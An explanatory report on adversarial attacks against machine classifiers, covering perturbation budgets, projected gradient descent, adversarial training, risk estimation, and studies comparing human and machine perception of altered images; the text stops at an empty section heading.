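# Predicting and estimating adversarial attacks on machine classifiers

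## What an attack on a classifier is, and what there is to predict

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Spam filters, malware scanners, face-recognition gates and the software that reads road signs for a car all work this way. An adversarial attack deliberately changes an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Anyone who deploys a classifier that somebody could gain from fooling has to forecast whether people will try, whether they will succeed, and how much damage would follow.

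This report covers attacks on a trained model while it is in use. Attackers can also corrupt the data a model learns from, which is called poisoning, but that is a separate subject.

### Scores, margins and accuracy

Most classifiers are functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written $\theta$. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image. The output is usually one probability per class. These probabilities are computed from raw scores, written $z_k(x)$ for class $k$, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts $\theta$ on labelled examples to make the outputs match the labels as closely as it can. After training, the weights stay fixed.

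The margin is the gap between the score of the correct class $y$ and the best score among the others:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

A positive margin means a correct answer. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie, and an attack changes an input so that it crosses this boundary. The margin measures distance to the boundary in units of score, but the size of an attack is measured in units of input, so a wide margin gives little protection if the scores change steeply as the input changes.

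Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs, none of them used in training, that a classifier labels correctly. It is an average over naturally occurring inputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning, point out that a classifier could score 100% and still mislabel a great many inputs that almost never occur by chance. An attacker can produce such inputs deliberately.

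### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that the classifier mislabels it while its true label stays the same. The second half of that definition is hard to check by machine, so researchers replace it with a perturbation budget: a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change $\delta$, small enough that the true label should survive. Two ways of measuring size dominate. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the Euclidean norm is the ordinary length of the whole change:

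$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The standard example is a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every colour value in the image by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range.

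The maximum norm and the Euclidean norm allow different attacks, so a result under one does not carry over to the other. CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255, the most the maximum-norm budget allows, gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74. That is too large for a common Euclidean budget for these images, 0.5. But the Euclidean budget lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, which the maximum-norm budget does not allow.

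Either way, the budget is only a proxy for "the true label stays the same", and an attack within the budget can still change the true label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a small test with people that roughly 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked within 8/255 no longer fit their original label. With large budgets the proxy fails completely. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey. Earlier work had reported 70% accuracy for a defence at a budget of 0.7, which only makes sense if the attack in that test was too weak.

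*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the idea of attacking a classifier to 1988, and demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that would make an image network answer with a wrong class of their choosing, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different data. Random noise did far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while crafted changes about a sixteenth the size left none.

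### Projected gradient descent

The attack that most later work takes as its reference is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label $y$. Training holds the data fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that number grows. The attack then repeats one update:

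$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number in the input by a small step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, because under a maximum-norm budget a small move costs the same on every number.
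4. Project (the $\Pi_\varepsilon$ in the formula): pull any number that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values in the valid range.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, then check whether the label has changed.

A small example shows the mechanics. Take a classifier with three inputs between 0 and 1 and two classes, A and B. Class B always scores zero, and class A scores

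$$z_A = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 - 0.9$$

For an input whose true class is A, the margin is $z_A$. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.6) has a margin of 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the classifier narrowly labels it correctly. This example uses a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255 (about 0.0078), and omits the random start to keep the arithmetic simple.

With the usual loss, $\log(1 + e^{-z_A})$, the gradient at this input is about −0.475 times the weights (2, −3, 1), or (−0.95, 1.43, −0.48). Its signs are minus, plus, minus, so the attacker subtracts 0.0078 from the first input, adds it to the second and subtracts it from the third, arriving at (0.4922, 0.2078, 0.5922). The margin drops by 0.0078 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.047, to 0.053, because each input moved in the direction that lowered the margin. The signs never change in a linear model, so a second step brings the margin to 0.006 and a third to −0.041,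 which flips the answer to B. Each input has then moved by 6/255, which is within the budget. A fourth step would use up the budget, and the projection would undo a fifth.

For a two-class linear model, a budget of $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.188. If no input values are too close to 0 or 1 to move by the full $\varepsilon$, an attack can succeed exactly when the input's margin is smaller than this limit, so we can predict the outcome without searching for an attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. With $n$ input values and an average absolute weight of $w$, the attacker can shift the score by $\varepsilon w n$, which grows with $n$ even though no single value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Random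 noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its typical effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$ if the weights are all about equally large. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the crafted change is then about 55 times as effective as the random one.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of length $\varepsilon$. This often works, but a deep network's gradient changes with the input, so PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one.

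PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input within the budget, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. That's reasonable, but failing to find a worse input doesn't prove that none exists, and more searching usually finds something. On their handwritten-digit network, going from one random start to 20 cut accuracy under a 100-step attack from 91.8% to 89.3%.

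### Adversarial training

The same attack also serves as a defence. Adversarial training means choosing weights that keep the loss low on attacked inputs:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization for each example, and in the outer minimization the trainer minimizes the average of those maxima over the data. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats this with the next batch.

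Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with the usual ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation per round as ordinary training. It also tends to lower clean accuracy. The larger CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Later work has recovered much of that loss. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues at 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under a standard set of attacks at 8/255. A network at the top of the field therefore still fails on about a quarter of small photographs in ten classes when they are altered in ways most people would overlook.

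### What the attacker knows, and what the tester counts

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Some attackers want one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack), while others will accept any wrong answer. The main division in what attackers know is between white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, and can compute the gradients that PGD needs. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study this case is to test a system against the worst adversary, which is not the same as the most likely one. A black-box attacker can only query the model or guess at it. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so relying on queries is less of a handicap than it sounds. An attacker who guesses attacks a surrogate model, which the attacker holds, and hopes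 for transfer, meaning that the same altered input also fools the target. Many cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's design but not its weights.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Changing either the attack or the budget can change the figure. The results below, from Mądry and colleagues, are all for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255.

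| Attack | Model on which the attacker computes gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One full-size step | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A surrogate: a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A surrogate: a copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

An attacker with the weights lowers the network's accuracy below 50%, while one with a poorly chosen surrogate barely lowers it. Any particular attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, so each accuracy measured under a white-box attack is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack within the budget.

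The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal within a stated number of attempts. It differs from 100% minus robust accuracy, which also counts images the network gets wrong without an attack. The network gets 54.2% of all images wrong under the 20-step attack, but it already got 12.7% wrong without it. If we assume those images stay wrong under attack, the attack succeeds on about 48% of the images the network first labelled correctly. The rate would be lower for a targeted attack and higher for an attacker who can keep trying.

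### Three quantities, and their product

The person responsible for a deployed classifier may want to know the chance that someone attacks it, the chance that an attack succeeds, or the cost to the system if one does. Together they give the expected loss:

$$\text{expected loss} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times E[\text{cost} \mid \text{success}]$$

The formula comes from security planning. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), RAND, the American policy research organisation, called the three terms threat, vulnerability and consequence, and defined each for a specific target, kind of attack and period. (When attacks are frequent, as with spam, the expected number of attacks in the period replaces the probability.) RAND judged threat to be probably the most uncertain of the three, since it depends on goals and abilities that attackers don't disclose. The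 same is probably true for classifiers, because owners can test a model's vulnerability by attacking it themselves as often as they like, but can't run a comparable experiment on strangers' intentions.

No single figure for "robustness" supplies any of these three. The 45.8% in the table, for example, is measured under attack, so it can't help predict whether an attack will come. Nor does it measure harm, because it counts a frog labelled as a ship the same as any other mistake. The harm depends on the system around the model, and a misread stop sign does little if the car also checks a map. The figure comes closest to measuring the chance of success, but only for an attacker who has the weights, runs 20 steps of PGD, respects a limit of 8/255 and picks images at random from something like the test set. Real attackers have no reason to respect the limit, and they seldom pick at random.

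That last point also makes multiplying the terms risky. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that methods built on this product can misdirect protective spending. One mistake is to average each term separately when the terms are correlated. Suppose a classifier screens items, 90% of which are worth $10 each and 10% of which are worth $1,000 each. Attacks succeed 10% of the time on the $10 items and 60% of the time on the $1,000 items. The average success rate is 15% and the average value is $109, which multiply to about $16 per attack. If attackers choose items at random, the true figure is $61, because the successes fall mostly on the valuable items. If they attack only the valuable items, it is $600.

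## How human and machine perception differ under perturbation

An altered input is an adversarial example only if its true label survives the change, and for photographs the only way to check is to ask people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) contrast photographs with tasks whose answers do not depend on an observer, such as whether a number is prime. The true label of an altered photograph is harder to define because the image no longer records a real scene. They follow the usual practice of using the label people gave the original image, assuming that a small change leaves it intact. Human judgement therefore determines both which attacked images are fair test items and what score we can reasonably expect from a classifier.

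Human judgement also depends on how long people look. Someone who sees a picture for a fifteenth of a second makes mistakes that the same person wouldn't make with a minute to study it. Researchers usually treat the unhurried judgement as correct and test hurried judgements against it. This works only if unhurried viewers still see the original class after the attack. If they see a different class, it is unclear whether the attack has fooled them or has turned the picture into something else.

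### Measuring the gap fairly

A classifier reports a score for every class, but people often perceive more than they can put into words. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argued that comparisons between people and machines therefore need "sensitive tests", which ask people to use what they perceived instead of describing it. They studied adversarial speech, which consists of garbled recordings that a speech recogniser accepts as commands and that people reportedly hear as noise. Earlier researchers had asked listeners to transcribe such recordings, and no listener could. Lepori and Firestone made recordings by the same method and asked listeners to choose between two options on each trial, so guessing would score 50%.

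- Asked which of two clips contained speech, when one was the other played backwards, listeners chose correctly 70.6% of the time.
- Asked whether a single clip contained speech, they scored 62.2%.
- They picked the missing last word of a familiar phrase 67.6% of the time.
- They picked the right answer to a spoken sum, such as six minus two, 64.6% of the time.

The transcription result is still the better guide to whether a bystander would know what command a phone had just received, while the forced choices show whether listeners perceived any of the message. The 62.2% figure gives an owner little reason to count on people noticing such an attack, because the experimenters had told those listeners to expect hidden messages in about half the clips.

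Forced choice can also overstate how well people and machines agree, because the options give hints. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often guess which label a machine will give an adversarial image. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this agreement was weak and depended on which images and wrong answers the experimenters picked. When they controlled for these choices, agreement fell to near chance.

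People also disagree with each other, so no model can predict every person's answer. The noise ceiling estimates the highest score a model could reach. A common way to calculate it is to predict each person's answer from the majority answer of the other people who saw the same image, then count how often that prediction is right. A model that matches people's answers 70% of the time is very good if the ceiling is 72% but poor if it is 95%.

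The attack is the hardest condition to equalise when comparing people with machines. Experimenters cannot run a white-box attack on a person, because they cannot compute gradients through a brain and a person's answers vary from one trial to the next. They have to attack surrogate networks and test whether the resulting perturbations also fool people. A fair comparison uses a network that also played no part in creating the attack, because testing the network under a white-box attack and people under a transfer attack exaggerates people's relative robustness.

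### What would count as an adversarial example for a person

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, apply the machine definition to people without loosening it. Take an image $x$ that the observer $f$ labels correctly as $y$, and choose any other class $t$ in advance. A targeted adversarial example is a change $\delta$ with

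$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(x+\delta) = t, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. Susceptibility means that such a change exists for an arbitrary image and an arbitrary target. Their illustration is a photograph of bananas. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, under 3 brightness levels out of 255, they made a standard network call it a crocodile. They conjecture that nobody can do this to a person, and they specify what would prove them wrong: a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile", with the picture at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and people choosing the crocodile.

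The definition excludes pictures that are hard to recognize, ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit, and visual illusions. These all depend on a particular image, whereas an attacker can start from almost any image and make an ordinary network fail.

I would expect the conjecture to hold, but the evidence for it is thinner than it looks.

Failing to find an adversarial example is weak evidence that none exists when no one can search for one properly. The conjecture is limited to a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255, and experimenters have mostly tested larger changes.

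### Brief glimpses and small nudges

Elsayed and colleagues designed their experiment to favour the attack. They optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once, because a change that fools many models is more likely to fool another, and they put a layer in front of each network that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Pixel values could change by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is four times the usual limit and large enough to notice. The 38 viewers saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that cut visual processing short. They then chose between two related classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage.

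In one control, the experimenters flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but misaligned it with the picture. The flipped version changed the answers of networks that weren't used to create the attack on fewer than 1.5% of images, against 57% to 89% for the real one. People made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the flipped one in 61 of the 91 sets of answers (most people did more than one pairing). In the other control, neither option was correct. For example, a viewer might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. People picked the attack's target class more often than chance, which loss of image quality alone can't explain.

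The effect was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment, and puts the extra errors at 4 to 9 percentage points relative to the flipped control. Wichmann and Geirhos object that the experiment was designed to test people under the conditions where they perform worst. Baseline accuracy was only about 75% on a two-way choice, and the classes were similar, unlike bananas and crocodiles. That is a fair objection to calling these adversarial examples in the strict sense, but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that perturbations optimised on networks carry some information that people also pick up.

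Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit, cut the budget to between 2 and 16 levels, and showed people two altered versions of one photograph side by side. In the most convincing of these experiments, with 389 people, one version pushed networks towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards a class such as "truck", while the photograph showed neither. People tended to choose the cat version when asked which looked more like a cat, and the truck version when asked which looked more like a truck. At a budget of 2 levels, they chose the version altered towards the class they were asked about on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that the attack had not used did so on 85.3%.

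Perturbations made on ordinary networks bias people slightly but rarely change the label they give an image, as is usually assumed. The people who showed this bias were not misclassifying anything, and others who had to name the object in a single altered image made few mistakes even when the perturbation reached 16 levels.

### Perturbations made on robust networks

The assumption fails for perturbations made using adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed altered photographs to 119 people, each photograph for 200 milliseconds with no masking pattern afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine animal classes. They made the alterations using four versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at different strengths.

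Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people. Within a Euclidean budget of 30, perturbations from a network with moderate adversarial training made people choose a class other than the original in about 90% of their answers. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing doesn't explain these results.

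The perturbation still had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as often as it disrupted a separately trained network of the same kind. Gaziv and colleagues chose that comparison because people and the network then both face a transfer attack. But the attack was optimised on a close relative of the network and not on anything much like a brain, so the factor of two may overstate the human advantage.

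The experiment does not refute the crocodile conjecture, because it allowed much larger changes than the conjecture does. These images contain 150,528 colour values, and a Euclidean length of 30 spread evenly over them changes each by about 20 levels out of 255. The largest change that a limit of 8/255 allows has a length of about 12, and the conjecture's limit of 0.01 allows 3.9. The experiment does undermine the idea that a change must leave the label intact if random noise of the same size would, since Gaziv and colleagues had chosen 30 as roughly the largest length at which random noise does not affect human recognition.

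"Fooled" is also probably the wrong word for these viewers. If nine in ten people no longer see a frog, even with more time to look, the picture is arguably no longer of a frog. A tester who still scores the classifier against "frog" is then penalising it for agreeing with people.

### The ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how often this happens in the best-known robustness test, CIFAR-10 at 8/255, after their own forecasts suggested that something was capping the scores. They had trained networks of eight sizes, on synthetic image sets of varying size and quality, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. With training images of perfect quality it reduces to

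$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the runs. A bigger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but nothing shrinks $E$. Converted into robust accuracy, that remainder puts the limit near 90%. Even reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they put at some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This extrapolates a long way, since their largest training run used about a billionth as much, but their formula did predict the loss on two image sets that they had left out of the fit.

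The researchers then looked at the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled each one. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, and the picture often showed that class clearly. The others mostly showed nothing recognisable.

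If we assume that people would get the remaining 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set is 90.46%. The table compares this with the network's score.

| | All 10,000 attacked images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network falls 26 points short of 100% and 17 points short of human accuracy, whichever column we use. About a third of the apparent shortfall therefore comes from the test, and the rest is a real gap between the network and human viewers. Reporting robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a fraction of 100% overstates how far machines have to go, but the problem remains unsolved.

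The 90% figure is less reliable than the match between the two estimates suggests. The human score comes from only three raters, all of whom worked on the project. It also measures how people handle attacks designed to fool a network, while the forecast limit describes how future networks will handle attacks designed to fool them. These two quantities have no obvious reason to be equal, and their closeness may be partly luck.

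The ceiling can vary with the classifier and the perturbation budget. The results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that attacks on less robust networks would produce fewer invalid images, and a smaller budget should do the same. To find the ceiling for a particular classifier, its owner has to show people a sample of the adversarial images it misclassified.

### Images chosen to split robust models

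If perturbations from robust networks also affect people's judgments, those networks may categorize the world much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with "controversial stimuli", images made so that two models confidently give different answers, which means at most one can match a person's.

They used four classifiers that had been through adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a budget of 4/255. For each pair of models they picked two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched for an image that the first model would call a lion and the second a race car. The search minimised

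$$-\log f_1(\text{lion} \mid x) - \log f_2(\text{race car} \mid x)$$

which is close to zero only when both models are nearly certain of their conflicting answers. Searching over raw pixels tends to produce meaningless patterns when both models are robust. Reznik and colleagues instead adjusted the inputs of an image generator trained on photographs, so that every result contained something like an object. An evolutionary search proposed batches of inputs, scored the resulting images and moved towards the better ones, without using the classifiers' gradients. With six pairs of models, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, they had 1,008 images.

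Sixty people then judged 168 images each, with no time limit, so that ten people saw each image. They chose between the two classes and rated their choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Test | Models' agreement with individual people | Agreement of the other viewers' majority |
|---|---|---|
| The four models, on images made to split them from another model | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same, counting only answers that people rated "certain" | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
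| 17 further robust models, on all images | 60.7–73.2% | 85.9% |

The four models predicted people's answers no better than chance, even though people mostly agreed with each other. On images where all ten viewers gave the same answer, the models matched it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When the analysis also used the strength of each model's preference, two of the four models showed a weak link with human answers.

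The study's design fixes average agreement in the first row at 50%, so that row doesn't show that robust models agree with people half the time. On each of these images the two models give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. The four models' scores accordingly average exactly 50%. One model could still have scored much higher than its rivals. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers whose choices followed one model's predictions, with a realistic amount of disagreement among them, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%. A classifier with human-like categories could therefore have stood out, but none of the four did.

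The first row is a severe test because the researchers kept only images that exposed a disagreement. Nobody knows how rare such images are among ordinary photographs, where robust models agree with people far more often, so the figure can't serve as an error rate for normal use. It better reflects the situation of an attacker who can make pictures freely, since such an attacker also searches for images that a particular model gets wrong.

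The gap between models and people is smaller for models that the search did not target. On images made so that two of the other models would disagree, the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. The 17 further models, all from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, averaged 67.3%, while one person agreed with another 81.3% of the time on the same images. Guessing would give 50%, so the 17 models had a little over half of the above-chance agreement that people have with each other. The images were still chosen because two robust models had disagreed about them, and a random sample of photographs would presumably show a smaller gap.

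Among those 17 models, higher robust accuracy did not go with better agreement with people. This makes sense because adversarial training keeps a model's answer steady within a small distance of each training image, and most of these pictures are far from any of those images. Gaziv and colleagues started from real photographs and found that a robust network could identify directions of change that also alter people's answers, but that doesn't require the network and people to place the boundary between classes in the same location.

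### Equal accuracy and equal errors

Most inputs that trouble a deployed classifier are blurred, noisy or badly lit, with no attacker involved. Machines have largely caught up with people in accuracy on such inputs. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 judgements from 90 people on distorted and otherwise unusual images. They found that the best models of the time beat people on most of the image sets. Wichmann and Geirhos add that models trained on at least 14 million images were near human level overall, though none came close to people on heavily blurred pictures.

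Newer models that handle both pictures and text are also near human level at identifying the distortion itself. In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) asked 18 of them to pick the type and severity of a distortion from four options. The best model scored 61.9%, between the average of three human experts (60.2%) and their majority vote (65.7%). The experts answered only 256 of the 13,500 questions, so the difference from the majority vote is within the margin of error. GPT-5.4, no longer OpenAI's newest model, scored 72.9% on the strongest distortions but only 38.4% on the mildest, so models of this kind may be poor at detecting faint changes. These scores do not measure whether the models still recognise the objects in the pictures.

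Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. Error consistency measures the overlap. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated, then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a classifier each classify 90% of images correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so the agreement expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is 0.82. Their error consistency, $\kappa$, is 1 if they fail on exactly the same images and about −0.11 if they never fail on the same image, because they then agree on only 80%. Their accuracy is the same in every case. In the data of Geirhos and colleagues, error consistency between people and even the best models was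 only about half as high as between one person and another.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the same human data because amounts of blur and contrast loss can't be compared directly. They graded each distortion by how far it lowered human accuracy, and excluded levels at which people were only guessing. They also measured how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong class. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks (an older design that builds up an image from small patches) erred more like people than vision transformers (a newer design that relates distant parts of an image directly) did, but under severe distortion the order reversed. Models trained on images together with text were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. The image-and-text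 models tested were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which date from 2021 and 2022, so newer ones may do better.

Low error consistency makes people's sense of which inputs are difficult a poor guide to where a classifier will fail. But it also means that a human reviewer will catch more of the classifier's mistakes, provided the reviewer looks at the image. In the example above, where the person and the classifier are each 90% accurate, both are wrong on 5.5% of images when $\kappa$ is 0.5, and on about 3.3% when $\kappa$ is 0.25.

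## When classifiers fail in ways people do not expect

Researchers have found a handful of conditions under which classifiers fail on inputs that people find easy. Each suggests a check.

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| The input has many values | Compare the damage from a crafted change with the damage from random noise of the same size |
| The classifier relies on patterns people don't use | Attack a separately trained model and see whether the altered inputs transfer |
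| Texture outweighs shape | Show objects with the surface of a different object |
| Objects appear in unusual poses or places | Rotate, shift and rescale the objects, and change the background |
| An attacker can place things in front of the camera | Print patches and repeating patterns, then film them at several distances and in different light |
| Inputs may belong to no class | Feed in noise and unrelated pictures, and record the confidence |
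| A small change can alter the true label | Edit inputs until people change their answer, and see whether the classifier changes too |

### Many input values

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues gets stronger as images get larger. If every weight has the same absolute size $w$, a crafted change of $\varepsilon$ to every value shifts a linear score by $\varepsilon w n$. With random directions, the variances of the separate effects add up to $n(\varepsilon w)^2$, so the typical shift is only $\varepsilon w\sqrt{n}$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has $n$ = 150,528 values, the ratio is

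$$\frac{\varepsilon w n}{\varepsilon w \sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n} = \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$$

For example, let $w$ be 0.001 and the margin 0.1. A crafted change closes that margin by moving each value by 0.17 brightness levels out of 255. Image files store only whole levels, but moving one value in six by a full level has the same effect. Random noise has to move every value by about 66 levels to have a typical effect as large.

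The ratio of 388 is the maximum for linear scores. With unequal weights the ratio is $\sum|w_i| / \sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, which is only about 32 if 1,000 of the values share all the weight equally. We also can't predict from the ratio whether an attack will succeed, since that depends on the margin. But the ratio does mean that a classifier's resistance to noise is very weak evidence of resistance to attack.

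Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a one-step attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also tried to defend a small neural network by training it on digits with random noise added. The network still misclassified at least 86% of attacked digits, compared with 89% with no defence and 18% after training on attacked digits.

### Patterns that people don't use

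A classifier can be right for reasons that no person would recognise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call any number computed from the input a feature, $f(x)$. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change the budget allows:

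$$\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Features that pass only the first test are useful but fragile. Ordinary training selects only for usefulness, so a classifier will learn these features wherever the data contains them. To find out whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10.

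1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and alter the image slightly until the classifier gives that class.
3. Relabel the image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled: a picture of a dog carries the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these images only, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

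With randomly chosen targets, the new classifier scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, each class had one fixed target, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from the visible animals would then call every dog in the test a cat, but the new classifier still scored 43.7%. It can only have learned from the faint changes, so the patterns in them must also occur in ordinary photographs and carry information about the class.

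Fragile features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned the most from those images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Some adversarial examples instead exploit a quirk of one particular network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with similar results (62.0% and 33.4%), then looked for such attacks. They trained four more copies of the network from different random starts and called a successful attack an "adversarial bug" if it barely changed the copies' average output. With the cutoff set at a tenth of the usual difference between real images of the two classes,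 about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were bugs at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. On an adversarially trained network, 37% were still bugs at 8/255.

Keeping the weights secret should therefore help most when the changes to the input are very small and when the model is adversarially trained. These figures probably overstate what an outsider can do, because the copies had the same design and training data as the target, and a real attacker's surrogate model may share neither.

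### Texture, pose and setting

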